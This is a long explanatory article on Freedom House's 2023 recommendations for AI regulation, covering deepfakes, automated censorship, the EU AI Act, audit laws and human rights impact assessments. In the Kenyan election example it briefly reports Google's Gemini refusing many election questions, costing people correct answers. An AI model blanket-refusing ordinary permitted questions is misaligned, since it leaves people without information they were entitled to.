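# Freedom House's Recommendations on AI Regulation in Freedom on the Net 2023

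## What is the report, and why does it make recommendations about AI?

Freedom House's *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is the thirteenth edition of *Freedom on the Net*, a yearly study of human rights online. Freedom House, a non-profit organisation in Washington founded in 1941, published it in October 2023, when ChatGPT was less than a year old and officials in the European Union, China and the United States were writing their first rules for such systems. The edition contains country scores, an essay on how governments and others use AI to censor, watch and deceive people, and a set of recommendations, many of them about AI, for governments and companies.

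### Freedom House and its index

Freedom on the Net measures what Freedom House calls internet freedom, which covers how easily people can get online, how much anyone restricts what they can read and publish there, and whether they suffer for what they post. The 2023 edition covers 70 countries, home to 88% of the world's internet users, from June 2022 to May 2023 (the "coverage period").

Each country receives a score from 0 (least free) to 100 (most free). Researchers determine the score by answering 21 questions, guided by nearly 100 subquestions. Five questions about obstacles to access are worth up to 25 points in total, eight about limits on content up to 35, and eight about violations of users' rights up to 40. A country with 70 points or more is rated Free, one with 40 to 69 Partly Free, and one with fewer than 40 Not Free. In 2023, Iceland scored highest with 94, the United States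 scored 76, and China scored lowest with 9.

More than 85 analysts and advisers contributed. At least one researcher or organisation drafts a report for each country, the researchers for each region meet to criticise and adjust the draft scores, and Freedom House's staff then check the facts and review every score. Researchers for 19 countries, including China, India and Russia, asked to remain anonymous. The scores are expert judgements made within a fixed framework, so small differences deserve some caution. Iran had the steepest fall of the year, and it was only five points, according to Freedom House's press release for the edition, *Advances in Artificial Intelligence Are Amplifying a Crisis for Human Rights Online* (2023).

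Freedom House's *Acknowledgements* (2023) lists ten funders of the work: Amazon, Google, Verizon, the US State Department's Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor, the Dutch foreign ministry, the Dutch Postcode Lottery, the Hurford Foundation, the Internet Society, Lilly Endowment and the New York Community Trust. Freedom House states that its donors do not influence its research priorities, findings or policy recommendations. Outsiders cannot verify this, but the report gives some reason to believe it. It lists Google and Twitch, Amazon's streaming service, among companies that cut teams working on subjects such as elections, AI ethics or content moderation. It also asks Congress to reform or repeal surveillance powers of the US government, which helped fund the work. Readers may want to check the evidence more carefully where the report praises a funder, as when it calls the US government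 the international leader against commercial spyware.

The US government had for years paid for a substantial part of *Freedom on the Net*. After it cancelled that funding in 2025, Freedom House had to end its longstanding contracts with researchers (Iyer and Hendrix 2025, *Global Internet Freedom Declines for 15th Consecutive Year*). For the October 2026 edition, Freedom House assessed 38 countries and paused its coverage of 34 others. Vesteinsson said at the launch that those 38 countries hold about 71% of the world's internet users (transcript in Hendrix 2026, *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet*). *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson 2026) reports a sixteenth consecutive yearly decline in internet freedom, with conditions worse in 16 countries and better in 8. Because the edition covered fewer countries, these counts are not directly comparable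 with those of 2023.

### The findings behind the recommendations

Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson (2023) begin *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence*, the title essay of the 2023 edition, by reporting that internet freedom had declined for the thirteenth year in a row. Conditions worsened in 29 of the 70 countries covered and improved in 20. People faced legal repercussions for what they had expressed online in a record 55 countries, and a record 41 governments blocked websites with political, social or religious content.

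Very little of the decline in internet freedom has to do with AI. Iran fell furthest because its government cut internet connections and blocked WhatsApp and Instagram during the protests that followed the death in custody of Jina Mahsa Amini in September 2022. Freedom on the Net 2023 itself refers to "crude digital repression", and the run of declines began more than a decade before ChatGPT came out. So the index cannot show that AI caused the decline. Funk and colleagues argue that AI amplifies repression by making censorship, surveillance and disinformation "easier, faster, cheaper, and more effective" for people already engaged in them.

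Much of that argument is based on two counts that don't come from the 0-to-100 scores. Freedom House's staff collected the information on AI separately, partly from the country reports and partly from outside sources such as the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database and the research firm Graphika.

Freedom on the Net 2023 reports that people in at least 16 countries used generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio or video, to distort information on political or social issues. Before Nigeria's February 2023 election, an AI-manipulated audio clip seemed to show an opposition presidential candidate planning to rig the ballot. In Pakistan, former prime minister Imran Khan shared an AI-generated video of a woman facing down riot police. In the United States, a video from the Republican primary campaign mixed three fabricated images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci,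 who had led the federal response to COVID-19, with three real photographs of the two men.

Funk and colleagues think that 16 is probably too low. Researchers, journalists and fact-checkers have trouble establishing whether AI made a given clip or picture, in part because many of the companies behind the tools do not require labels, and fakes that nobody recognises are not counted. The same difficulty can also inflate the count, as one of the report's cases suggests. In April 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, a senior politician in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed embarrassing recordings as machine-made, but independent researchers found that at least one of them was authentic. Still, an undercount seems more likely, because fact-checkers can miss a good fake more easily than they can mistake a real recording for one.

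The figure's bigger limitation is that it measures spread, not effect. A country counts the same whether it had one audio clip or a long campaign. Videos from a fake news station called Wolf News, which promoted the Chinese Communist Party, were poor quality and reached few people. Human labour was also far more common than AI. At least 47 governments used commentators to manipulate online discussion, double the number a decade earlier.

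Investigators who know that AI made something may still misidentify who was responsible, as Freedom House did. In November 2023, it corrected the essay, which had described Synthesia, a company that sells AI-generated video, as the creator of a broadcast from House of News Español, a news channel that does not exist. Synthesia's clients had made the broadcast with its tool, which the company said violated its terms. This distinction matters to lawmakers because the maker of a tool and its user can have different duties.

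The other count concerns censorship. In at least 22 countries, laws require social media companies to use automated systems to remove content, or push them towards it by setting tight deadlines. (The summary at the top of the web version has 21, but the body of the essay, the printed edition and the press release all have 22.) In the press release, Freedom House writes that these laws "mandate" machine learning, which overstates the evidence because the count includes laws that only encourage it. The count also doesn't measure how strictly the laws are enforced. But laws are public documents, so this figure is easier to check than the one for fakes.

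All of these harms have already happened, and Funk and colleagues emphasize them deliberately. Much of the public argument about AI in 2023 concerned existential risk, the possibility that future systems could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Funk and colleagues give the subject one sentence, writing that such risks should not "overshadow" the ways in which AI undermines internet freedom today. This is a claim about priorities. They do not argue that existential risks are unreal, or try to show that attention to them had pushed censorship or surveillance off anyone's agenda. None of their recommendations is aimed directly at existential risks, though some, such as independent audits, could arguably help address them too.

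Freedom House also expects that AI could help people get around censorship, expose false information and document human rights abuses. This is one reason it recommends regulating AI and banning only a few uses outright.

### The standards that Freedom House applies

Governments that censor usually say they are protecting the public, and sometimes they are. Freedom House therefore uses international human rights standards to distinguish legitimate rules from repression. These standards consist of the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the treaties that followed it, along with the tests for when a state may restrict those rights.

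The UN General Assembly adopted the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* on 10 December 1948. Freedom House names Article 19 of the declaration as the basis of its index. Under that article, everyone has the right to freedom of opinion and expression, including the freedom "to seek, receive and impart information and ideas through any media". Article 29 allows states to limit people's rights, including this one, by law for the sake of other people's rights, morality, public order and the general welfare in a democratic society.

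A later treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds the states that have joined it and has its own Article 19 on expression. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 34* (2011) explains how to apply that article. A restriction on expression must be based on a law that is precise enough for people to know what it forbids and that doesn't leave officials free to decide as they like. The only permitted aims are protecting the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, public health or public morals. The restriction must also be necessary, meaning that the state needs it to achieve the aim, and proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than the aim requires. If a milder measure would achieve the aim, the harsher one is not proportionate.

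In Brazil, for example, the messaging service Telegram failed to hand over user data about neo-Nazi chat groups in April 2023. A judge found that it had broken the rules on keeping data and ordered the whole service blocked. The block had a legitimate aim and a legal basis, but it would have cut off every Telegram user in the country over a dispute about a few groups. Days later another judge lifted the block as too broad and imposed a daily fine, which put pressure on the company without cutting off its users. Freedom House calls the fine "more proportionate". Still, the two judges reached different decisions about the same conduct. Courts and legislators can use the tests to work out which questions to ask, but they still have to judge each case.

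The UN Human Rights Committee wrote the general comment long before chatbots, but two more of its points are relevant to AI. First, states must also protect people's freedom of expression against private parties, to the extent that the right can apply between private parties. A government that regulates technology companies for this purpose is therefore acting on a duty it has under the treaty. Second, the committee accepts that a state may restrict expression to protect the right to vote, for example against intimidation of voters, as long as it does not impede political debate. A law against AI fakes in election campaigns would have to meet the same condition.

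### Five groups of recommendations

Freedom House sorts its recommendations into five groups, each addressing governments first and then companies. Only one group has AI in its heading, but all five include proposals on AI, counting the requests for transparency about algorithms.

| Group | Main concern | Where AI comes in |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom of expression and access to information | Open networks and platforms; safe harbour, the legal protection of platforms from liability for most of what users post | Transparency about the algorithms that recommend and moderate content |
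| Information integrity | Reliable information online, independent media, digital literacy | The main requirements for AI laws; labels for AI-generated content and tools to detect it |
| Government surveillance | Surveillance that is legal, necessary and proportionate; strong encryption | The same tests for AI-driven and biometric surveillance; bans on certain uses in the EU |
| Personal data | Privacy laws and people's control over their own data | Limits on how companies use personal data to develop and run AI |
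| A free and open internet | Cooperation among democracies, support for tools against censorship, sanctions | Human rights impact assessments that companies publish before they launch AI services |

The AI recommendations are spread across different groups because the report sees AI as an amplifier. If AI mostly worsens existing problems, much of the remedy already exists too. Funk and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to carry out older solutions thoroughly, such as collecting less data and reforming surveillance law, alongside any new rules for AI. A reader who turns only to the group on information integrity would miss the proposals on facial recognition and training data. Impact assessments appear both as a proposed legal requirement and as something companies should do in any case.

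Most of the specific requests are addressed to the US Congress, US regulators, and the lawmakers who were then negotiating the EU's AI Act. The worst findings come from China, Myanmar and Iran, whose rulers are unlikely to take advice from an organisation in Washington. Freedom House focuses on democracies because, it argues, governments learn from one another, and leaders in less free countries often point to what democracies have done to justify their own repression. On that view, a careful AI law in a democracy protects people at home and removes an excuse for repression abroad. The effect at home is much easier to check than the effect abroad, for which Freedom House refers only in general terms to its own research.

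## What does the report want AI laws to require?

Much of what Freedom House wants in an AI law follows the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released in October 2022. Its five principles are that AI systems should be safe and effective, that they should not discriminate, and that people should control the data about them, know when a system affects them and why it reached its result, and be able to turn to a human instead. The Blueprint is not binding, but Freedom House wants legislators to make such principles compulsory and to enforce them through measures such as independent audits, appeals, and regulators with enough money and expertise to check what companies do.

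### One wrong refusal

Suppose a woman applies to her city for help with the rent. The city sorts applications with software from a private vendor, the software wrongly matches her with someone who owes the city money, and her application is rejected.

Several safeguards should have worked before she applied. Freedom House asks for protections against "ineffective and unsafe systems", which presumably means the vendor must show that its software matches people to the right records. The vendor and the city would have to disclose how they designed and tested the system, how they use it and what effects it has. An auditor independent of both would check their claims. The applicant would not have to do anything. She will probably never read the technical disclosures, but a journalist or a tenants' group might, and discover that the same mistake had affected hundreds of people.

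If the software makes this mistake mostly with Vietnamese names, for example, it also discriminates. Freedom House describes algorithmic discrimination as bias in the training data that appears in a program's results. That description is too narrow here, because the fault could lie in the rule for comparing names. The Blueprint's definition fits better because it covers unjustified differences in how a system treats people, whatever the technical cause.

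Once the refusal arrives, the woman needs notice that software was involved and an explanation that a debt decided the matter. Without the explanation, she might spend weeks proving her income, which nobody had doubted. Knowing both, she could ask for a human to review the case, but that only helps if the caseworker can see the records and has the authority to overrule the software. Staff may also trust a machine's answer too readily, a tendency known as automation bias.

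The woman's right of appeal is less certain. Freedom House's recommendations call for appeal and redress "in cases of discrimination by AI systems", which would not cover a simple mix-up. The essay in the same report, in a passage on laws covering online content and AI, calls for both without that condition. Legislators would do better to follow the essay, because a wrongful refusal costs her the same rent whether it results from discrimination or a mix-up.

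The Freedom Online Coalition's *Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024) fills in some of the missing detail. The coalition is a group of governments that promise to defend human rights online. The statement calls on governments to assess high-risk systems before using them, notify people of adverse decisions, and write redress procedures that name who is responsible and set deadlines for acting. It also calls for opt-outs "when appropriate". But the statement isn't legally binding, leaves out national security, and covers only AI that governments use or buy. Freedom House's demands would also apply to a private landlord who screened the same woman with the same software.

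Freedom House does not answer the hardest questions in drafting an AI law: which systems are important enough to need an audit, who should pay the auditor, and what should happen when a system fails.

### Evidence from New York's audit law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a low one and keep using the tool, though ordinary discrimination law still applies.

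For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. The students found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may not be breaking the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace human discretion, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer is breaking the law or isn't covered by it.

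For *Auditing Work* (2024), Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law. They concluded that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt, and that auditors struggled to get data from employers and vendors. Enforcement was also weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies.

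Audits can change what companies do, at least when the results are public and embarrassing. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, retested the face-analysis products of three companies that had done badly in an earlier public audit. All three had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. No law had required the first audit. The auditors chose the companies, ran the tests themselves and published the companies' names, whereas New York let employers decide whether they needed an audit.

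The New York evidence is mostly about a badly designed audit requirement, so it is of little use for judging whether a good audit finds discrimination. It does support Freedom House's demand for capable regulators, because an audit requirement without a capable regulator seems to produce very few audits.

### Are human rights the right basis?

All of these safeguards are based on how a system affects a person's rights, and some legal scholars doubt that this is enough. Nathalie Smuha, in *Beyond a Human Rights-Based Approach to AI Governance* (2021), examines the complaint that human rights are too abstract and too individualistic to guide AI law. An engineer can't work out from a right to privacy how many wrong matches are acceptable, and two honest judges can weigh the same right differently.

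Smuha replies that abstract rights need concrete rules, and that legislators should write them. The tests of legality, necessity and proportionality are also more useful than critics acknowledge. The Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, human rights groups, academics and investors, applies them in its *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* to laws that make AI developers assess risks. In China, such assessments serve "core socialist values" and can force developers to censor speech that human rights law protects. Elsewhere, an assessment can reveal that a model leaks personal data or treats one group worse than another. Human rights standards give a reason to accept one duty and reject the other, even though the two look much alike on paper.

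The complaint about individualism is harder to answer. In *Beyond the Individual* (2021), Smuha herself argues that AI can harm society in ways that don't reduce to injuries to particular people. If a campaign uses AI to slightly manipulate millions of voters, the election may be less fair even if perhaps no single voter can show a loss that a court would recognise. The Global Network Initiative runs into a related difficulty with export controls on computer chips. These controls affect expression and privacy so indirectly that it is hard to establish the "direct and immediate connection" that the necessity test requires.

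Smuha's remedy is based on environmental law, where the public can obtain information and take part in decisions without first proving personal harm. Smuha proposes public oversight of AI, independent monitoring of its effects on society, and rights to information and participation. Freedom House already asks for much of this, in the form of audits, transparency about effects and a role for civil society. Its proposals are therefore less individualistic than the phrase "rights-based" suggests. But Freedom House does not ask that a group be able to challenge a system in court when no individual can show discrimination.

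### Surveillance that the EU was asked to ban

Freedom House wanted some uses of AI banned because it did not think safeguards were enough. It asked the EU's negotiators to prohibit facial recognition, "predictive policing" (forecasting who will commit crimes or where) and real-time biometric identification (comparing people's faces or other bodily features with a watchlist as they pass a camera) in the AI Act. It objected that AI surveillance treats everyone as a possible wrongdoer and lets governments track protesters.

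Freedom House's request for a ban on facial recognition may be broader than it intended. The ban would also cover phones that check their owner's face, which Freedom House does not appear to want banned. Elsewhere in the same section, it asks only that biometric surveillance be legal, necessary and proportionate, which implies that some of it could be acceptable.

The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and the prohibitions in Article 5 have applied since 2 February 2025.

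| Freedom House's request | What Article 5 prohibits | What the AI Act still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Ban facial recognition | Scraping faces indiscriminately from the internet or CCTV to build databases; using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation | Confirming someone's identity; searching recorded footage, under conditions |
| Ban predictive policing | Predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits | Forecasts about places; tools that support a human assessment of facts linked to a crime |
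| Ban real-time biometric identification | Police use in public spaces | Searches for missing people and certain victims, for suspects in listed serious crimes, and in response to threats to life or of terrorism |

To use one of the exceptions for real-time identification, police need a national law that permits it and authorisation from a court or independent authority. In an emergency, they can start without authorisation if they apply for it within 24 hours. The list of serious crimes has 16 entries, from murder and terrorism to environmental crime. The European Parliament had voted in June 2023 for a ban on real-time identification without these exceptions, so a version closer to Freedom House's request was under consideration when the report came out.

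Even a search for a kidnapped child, probably the easiest case to defend as proportionate, requires cameras to scan every passer-by. Once a city has installed them, a later government can use them to look for other people. This is the best argument for a complete ban, and the exceptions do not address it. The act does not cover national security at all. Police can also still search recorded footage, so they can identify protesters just as well the next day.

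This soon became a practical problem in Hungary. In March 2025, its parliament banned events such as Budapest Pride and allowed the police to identify participants with facial recognition. Privacy International's *The 'Authoritarian Use of Technology'* (2026) opens with a chapter on facial recognition, including a section on its use at protests.

### Limits on personal data

Surveillance systems need data, and governments can often buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Freedom House therefore asked Congress to stop US agencies from buying such data about Americans from brokers. It also wanted a federal privacy law that included two long-standing principles of data protection. Data minimisation means that a company collects and keeps only the data it needs for a specific purpose, and purpose limitation means that it may not later use the data for something else. For example,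 a service that stores people's holiday photos could not use them to train a facial recognition system.

Freedom House considers both principles especially relevant to generative AI because developers harvest material online without people's consent. If applied strictly, the principles would disrupt the usual way of training large models, and Freedom House does not discuss how much disruption it would accept. The principles also conflict somewhat with its demand for audits. An auditor who wants to know whether a hiring tool disadvantages Black women needs to know which applicants are Black women, and a careful company avoids collecting that kind of data. The AI Act deals with this by letting providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. A US privacy law would need a similar exception.

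### The American order and its revocation

Within weeks, on 30 October 2023, President Biden signed the executive order that Freedom House had asked for. The order listed the Blueprint among the steps it would build on. *Governments Want to Ease AI Regulation for Innovation, But Do Citizens Agree?* (Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues, 2025) quotes the administration's list of aims for the order, including that it "protects Americans' privacy, advances equity and civil rights". In March 2024 the White House budget office told federal agencies to test systems that affect people's rights, notify people of adverse decisions and provide human consideration, or stop using those systems. Most private companies, including the imaginary vendor of the rent software when it sells to a landlord, had no comparable duties, because a president can't create them without Congress.

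President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but some of the protections inside government survived. The budget office's April 2025 replacement rules still require agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects, and offer people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate.

Freedom House praised Biden's order against commercial spyware but asked Congress to write it into law so that it would outlast the administration. It also wanted legislation on AI, but by the end of 2025 Congress had passed neither a general law on people's rights in relation to AI nor a comprehensive privacy law. A House committee cancelled its session on the American Privacy Rights Act in June 2024. In April 2024, the House passed a bill to stop government agencies from buying data to avoid warrants, but the Senate never voted on it. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Freedom House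 had urged to restrain data brokers, proposed a rule in December 2024 and withdrew it five months later.

By then the administration was working against new AI rules. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The public doesn't seem to have wanted this change. Helberger and colleagues report that citizens in the six countries they surveyed in 2025 did not favour deregulation or unchecked AI innovation.

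The United States also left the Freedom Online Coalition, which Freedom House had wanted to become a stronger diplomatic force. The State Department's release of the coalition's 2024 statement on government AI, reproduced in Freedom Online Coalition (2024), listed the United States among 40 member states. A year later, 24 members and Taiwan, an observer, signed the coalition's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2025), but the United States did not. In January 2026, a White House memorandum listed the coalition among organisations to leave, and the United States gave formal notice on 10 February, according to the Freedom Online Coalition (2026).

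The 2025 statement overlaps with Freedom House's demands on redress, independent evaluation and human oversight, but it has many loopholes. For example, it says governments should require companies to investigate their effects on human rights "where appropriate", and should "explore" legal frameworks with enforceable remedies.

Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) says that "implementation has lagged behind rhetoric". The remark covers 15 years of advice on internet freedom, not only the AI proposals, but it fits the American record well. It fits the EU's record less well, since the prohibitions there are binding even where they are narrower than Freedom House wanted. Freedom House now also asks governments that build their own AI to collect only the data a necessary service requires and to let affected communities comment on the risks. In 2026 it added agentic AI, meaning systems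 that carry out tasks with little human intervention. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, report that it wants policymakers to put internet freedom at the centre of decisions about such systems.

### Why civil society should come in early

Freedom House wants non-profit groups, journalists and activists involved "from the start", before legislators have settled what a law covers. New York's hiring law shows why the timing matters. After lobbyists narrowed its definition of a hiring tool, even good auditors could do little for applicants whose employers considered themselves exempt.

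Civil society can also uncover things that officials would rather keep quiet. In Taiwan, technology experts investigated website blocking until the authorities admitted that the police had bypassed a requirement for judicial oversight. Outside groups may similarly notice a failure in an AI system by collecting complaints about problems that each affected person takes for an isolated mistake. Freedom House's *Advances In AI are Compounding Internet Freedom’s Decline* (2023), an article published the day after the report, says that civil society had so far been "far too left out" of policymakers' work on AI governance.

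Freedom House is itself a civil society organisation, so it has an interest here. Such groups are also unelected and disagree with one another. These are reasons to let legislators make the final decisions, but not strong reasons to exclude the groups, since companies will send lobbyists anyway.

Governments can endorse the principle without following it. Georgia signed the coalition's 2025 statement, which calls for "meaningful participation from civil society", about a year after its parliament passed a law forcing groups with more than 20% foreign funding to register as serving foreign interests. Freedom House had asked the coalition to create a way of evaluating whether its members live up to its principles, and Georgia is a good example of why it needs one.

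There has been more access at the United Nations, which held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026. The Freedom Online Coalition urged that the process be open, inclusive and consistent with human rights law, according to CADE's *Freedom Online Coalition calls for rights-based AI governance at UN dialogue*. The Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) says that a network of civil society groups, academics and companies sent in submissions and met in Geneva immediately after the dialogue. Its *Governing AI Together* (2026) reports that 180 people attended a related meeting on 8 July. It is not yet clear whether the network changed anything that governments will do.

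Taking part also costs money, so Freedom House asked governments to give these groups resources as well as include them. Hendrix and Jahangir report that the US funding cuts have since affected Freedom House's own ability to sustain a network of more than 200 defenders of internet freedom, the kind of people it wanted legislators to consult.

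## Why does the report distrust self-regulation, and what does it ask of companies?

Congress has not passed a general AI law, so Americans depend largely on what AI companies choose to do. Freedom House calls self-regulation "an important starting point" but also wants outside oversight, because social media companies had recently cut back their safety work. It asks AI companies to study how a new service could affect people's rights and to publish the study before launch. It also asks governments to require such studies.

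### What happened at the platforms

In the United States, social media companies have mostly written their own rules about what users may post and hired their own staff to enforce them. No law required them to employ a certain number of moderators or an expert on Ethiopian politics. These were business decisions, so managers could reverse them when money was tight or the company was sold.

After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, the company dismissed experts on human rights, on trust and safety (the work of setting and enforcing rules for users), and on Africa, Asia and Latin America. It began charging for the interface that outsiders had used to collect posts in bulk, published less about government demands, and paused its reports to Lumen, a public database of orders to remove content. Meta, Google, Microsoft, Snap and Twitch also laid off safety staff, which Freedom House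 attributes to economic concerns.

Freedom House gives no figures for the cuts, but Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, later obtained some from X with a legal notice. By May 2023, X had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% worldwide and 45% in the Asia-Pacific region. These figures don't measure how much harm the cuts did, and Freedom House doesn't try to measure it. Its argument depends only on the claim that a company can drop safety work whenever it likes, and X's cuts are good evidence of that.

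Freedom House expects AI companies to face the same temptation, because they too want to make a profit. In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety and security. Four of the seven had just laid off safety staff, counting Twitch as part of Amazon.

The commitments have had mixed results. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was 52%, and 11 companies scored zero on protecting their models from theft. The study may understate what companies do, since a company with excellent security that it kept secret would also have scored zero. But outsiders can hardly rely on promises they cannot check. AI companies can also reorganise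 safety work as easily as platforms can. In July 2023, OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had at the time to a new team working on controlling superintelligent AI, and in May 2024 it disbanded the team.

### Does the comparison hold for AI?

Studies before launch are more useful for AI than they were for social media, because an AI developer builds the system that generates the answers and can test it before anyone uses it. Social media platforms mostly spread what other people write, and they can't review posts in advance.

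AI developers have also earned more revenue from subscriptions and business customers than from advertising, which gives them less reason to keep people scrolling. This difference may be shrinking, since OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Business customers want reliable products, and a bank will not keep a chatbot that gives false interest rates. But customers have little reason to pay to protect strangers. If someone uses a voice generator to fake a speech by a candidate, the candidate is neither the developer's customer nor its user. The comparison with social media is most convincing for harms of this kind.

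People also disagree about what lawmakers should have learned from social media. In June 2025 the US Senate was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the House had already approved. The law professor Mark Bartholomew argues in the University at Buffalo's *Proposed 10-year ban on state AI laws would repeat social media mistakes* (2025) that lawmakers waited too long to regulate social media. Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook in 2004 and first testified before Congress in 2018, and by then the companies were rich enough to influence any rules. Bartholomew blames the delay for election interference, political polarisation and harm to teenagers' mental health, and wants minimum federal standards that states can add to. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the ban.

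ITIF's *Will AI Regulation “Avoid Past Mistakes” or Just Make Different Ones?*, from January 2025, calls the comparison a "false equivalency". ITIF, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, points out that people still disagree about what better social media would look like, with some wanting platforms to remove more speech and others less. It also argues that laws can backfire, since rules against online sex trafficking can endanger sex workers and greater liability would lead platforms to censor more.

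Bartholomew's claim about what delay caused is hard to test because nobody can observe how the last twenty years would have gone with earlier laws. The evidence that social media harmed teenagers' mental health is also in dispute. But ITIF concedes that Congress should have passed a privacy law years ago, an example of the hesitation Bartholomew complains about. ITIF's warning also applies much better to rules about what people may say than to most of what Freedom House wants from companies. Lawmakers who disagree about which posts a platform should remove could still agree that it should publish what it knows about the risks.

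### A chatbot before an election

Freedom House asks companies to "conduct and publish human rights impact assessments" before they launch an AI service or take it to a new market. It does not describe a method, but the usual one comes from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Nonnecke and Dawson (2022) explain in *Human rights impact assessments for AI* that the company works out who may be affected, which rights are relevant, how its plans could harm those people, and what would reduce the risk.

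Suppose a company plans to open its chatbot to users in Kenya in June 2027, two months before a general election. It first has to decide what the assessment covers. If it looks only at the text chat, it will miss the voice feature and the campaign consultants who build their own tools on the same model.

Next it lists the people who could be affected. Voters will ask the chatbot where and how to vote. Candidates, journalists and election officials may never use it, but other people could use it to impersonate them. The company should talk to Kenyan organisations at this stage, because its staff in California may not recognise an ethnic insult in Swahili or Nairobi slang.

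Several rights are at risk. A wrong answer about registration can cost someone their vote. People may reveal their political opinions in a chat, so privacy matters. If the chatbot makes more mistakes in Swahili than in English, it treats one group of citizens worse than another.

The company then estimates how likely and how severe each harm is. If 500,000 people ask how to vote and 2% get a wrong answer, 10,000 people are misinformed. Under the Guiding Principles, severity depends on how grave a harm is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. Someone who misses a vote because of a wrong answer can't get it back. A fake recording of a candidate calling for attacks on a rival's supporters is probably much less likely, but it could contribute to violence like that after Kenya's 2007 election, which killed more than 1,000 people. The company should still deal with that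 risk early.

The chatbot could send people with questions about voting to the electoral commission. The company could test it in Swahili, block imitations of candidates' voices and have Kenyan staff on duty during the campaign. It could also make the chatbot refuse questions about the election, as Google's Gemini did with many such questions in 2024, but then people would lose correct answers as well as wrong ones. If the safeguards fail in testing, the company should wait until after the election. Nonnecke and Dawson write that an assessment of an AI system should be able to end in cancelling it; without that option, the assessment only helps the company choose which safeguards to advertise.

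The company would publish its findings before June, leaving out details that would help people get around the filters. Kenyan journalists could then check whether the chatbot really refuses to imitate a candidate. The company would repeat the work after any substantial change to the model, and again after the vote, when it could compare the complaints it received with the harms it had predicted.

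This is a lot of work for one country, and companies often launch chatbots in more than a hundred at once. Taken literally, Freedom House's request would require an assessment covering all of them. The Global Network Initiative's version is more practical. It wants companies to check continuously for human rights risks in all their AI work, and recommends detailed assessments "in certain circumstances", such as a new product or entry into certain countries. A company could then do a full study for Kenya before an election and a much shorter one for Iceland.

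Freedom House refers companies to the Global Network Initiative's principles, which are mainly about government demands. If a Kenyan ministry ordered a company to stop its chatbot from discussing a protest, a company following these principles would document the order, check whether it was lawful and necessary, interpret it as narrowly as possible, and challenge it if it went too far. Companies join the initiative by choice, but independent assessors periodically review what members do.

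### What companies have published

Few published assessments resemble the Kenyan example. The Global Network Initiative lists AI-related ones for Microsoft, Intel and Google. Microsoft commissioned its assessment after pressure from shareholders, and it covered cloud and AI products for US police and immigration agencies. Google's covered a tool that recognises celebrities in video. Google published an executive summary, limited the tool to approved customers and let celebrities opt out, so an assessment before launch can change a product. None of the three examined a general-purpose chatbot before its release.

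AI developers do publish "system cards" describing the tests they ran on a new model. These can cover some of the same dangers, such as biased answers or help with election fraud. But a system card usually starts from what the model can do, whereas a human rights assessment starts from the people the model may affect and would cover Kenya specifically.

The best-known assessment of a platform, a study Facebook commissioned of its own role in Myanmar, came too late. Facebook published it in November 2018, more than a year after the army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya out of the country. The company accepted the finding that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence. Nonnecke and Dawson report that scholars still criticised the study for missing the most important harms of Facebook's AI tools. They also note that Microsoft publishes a yearly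 human rights report but does not have to explain in detail how it addressed the risks or responded to criticism from civil society.

### What Article 27 requires

Freedom House asked the EU to make companies assess how any use of AI that puts human rights at risk would affect fundamental rights. The EU did this only in part. The original wording of the AI Act's requirement, on the European Commission's *Article 27* page, applies to organisations that use certain "high-risk" systems rather than to the companies that make them. Before first using a system, these organisations must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

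The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. The European Commission's *Recital 96* lists education, healthcare and housing as examples. The duty also covers anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city that uses AI to sort applications for rent assistance would have to do an assessment, and so would a bank that uses it to score borrowers.

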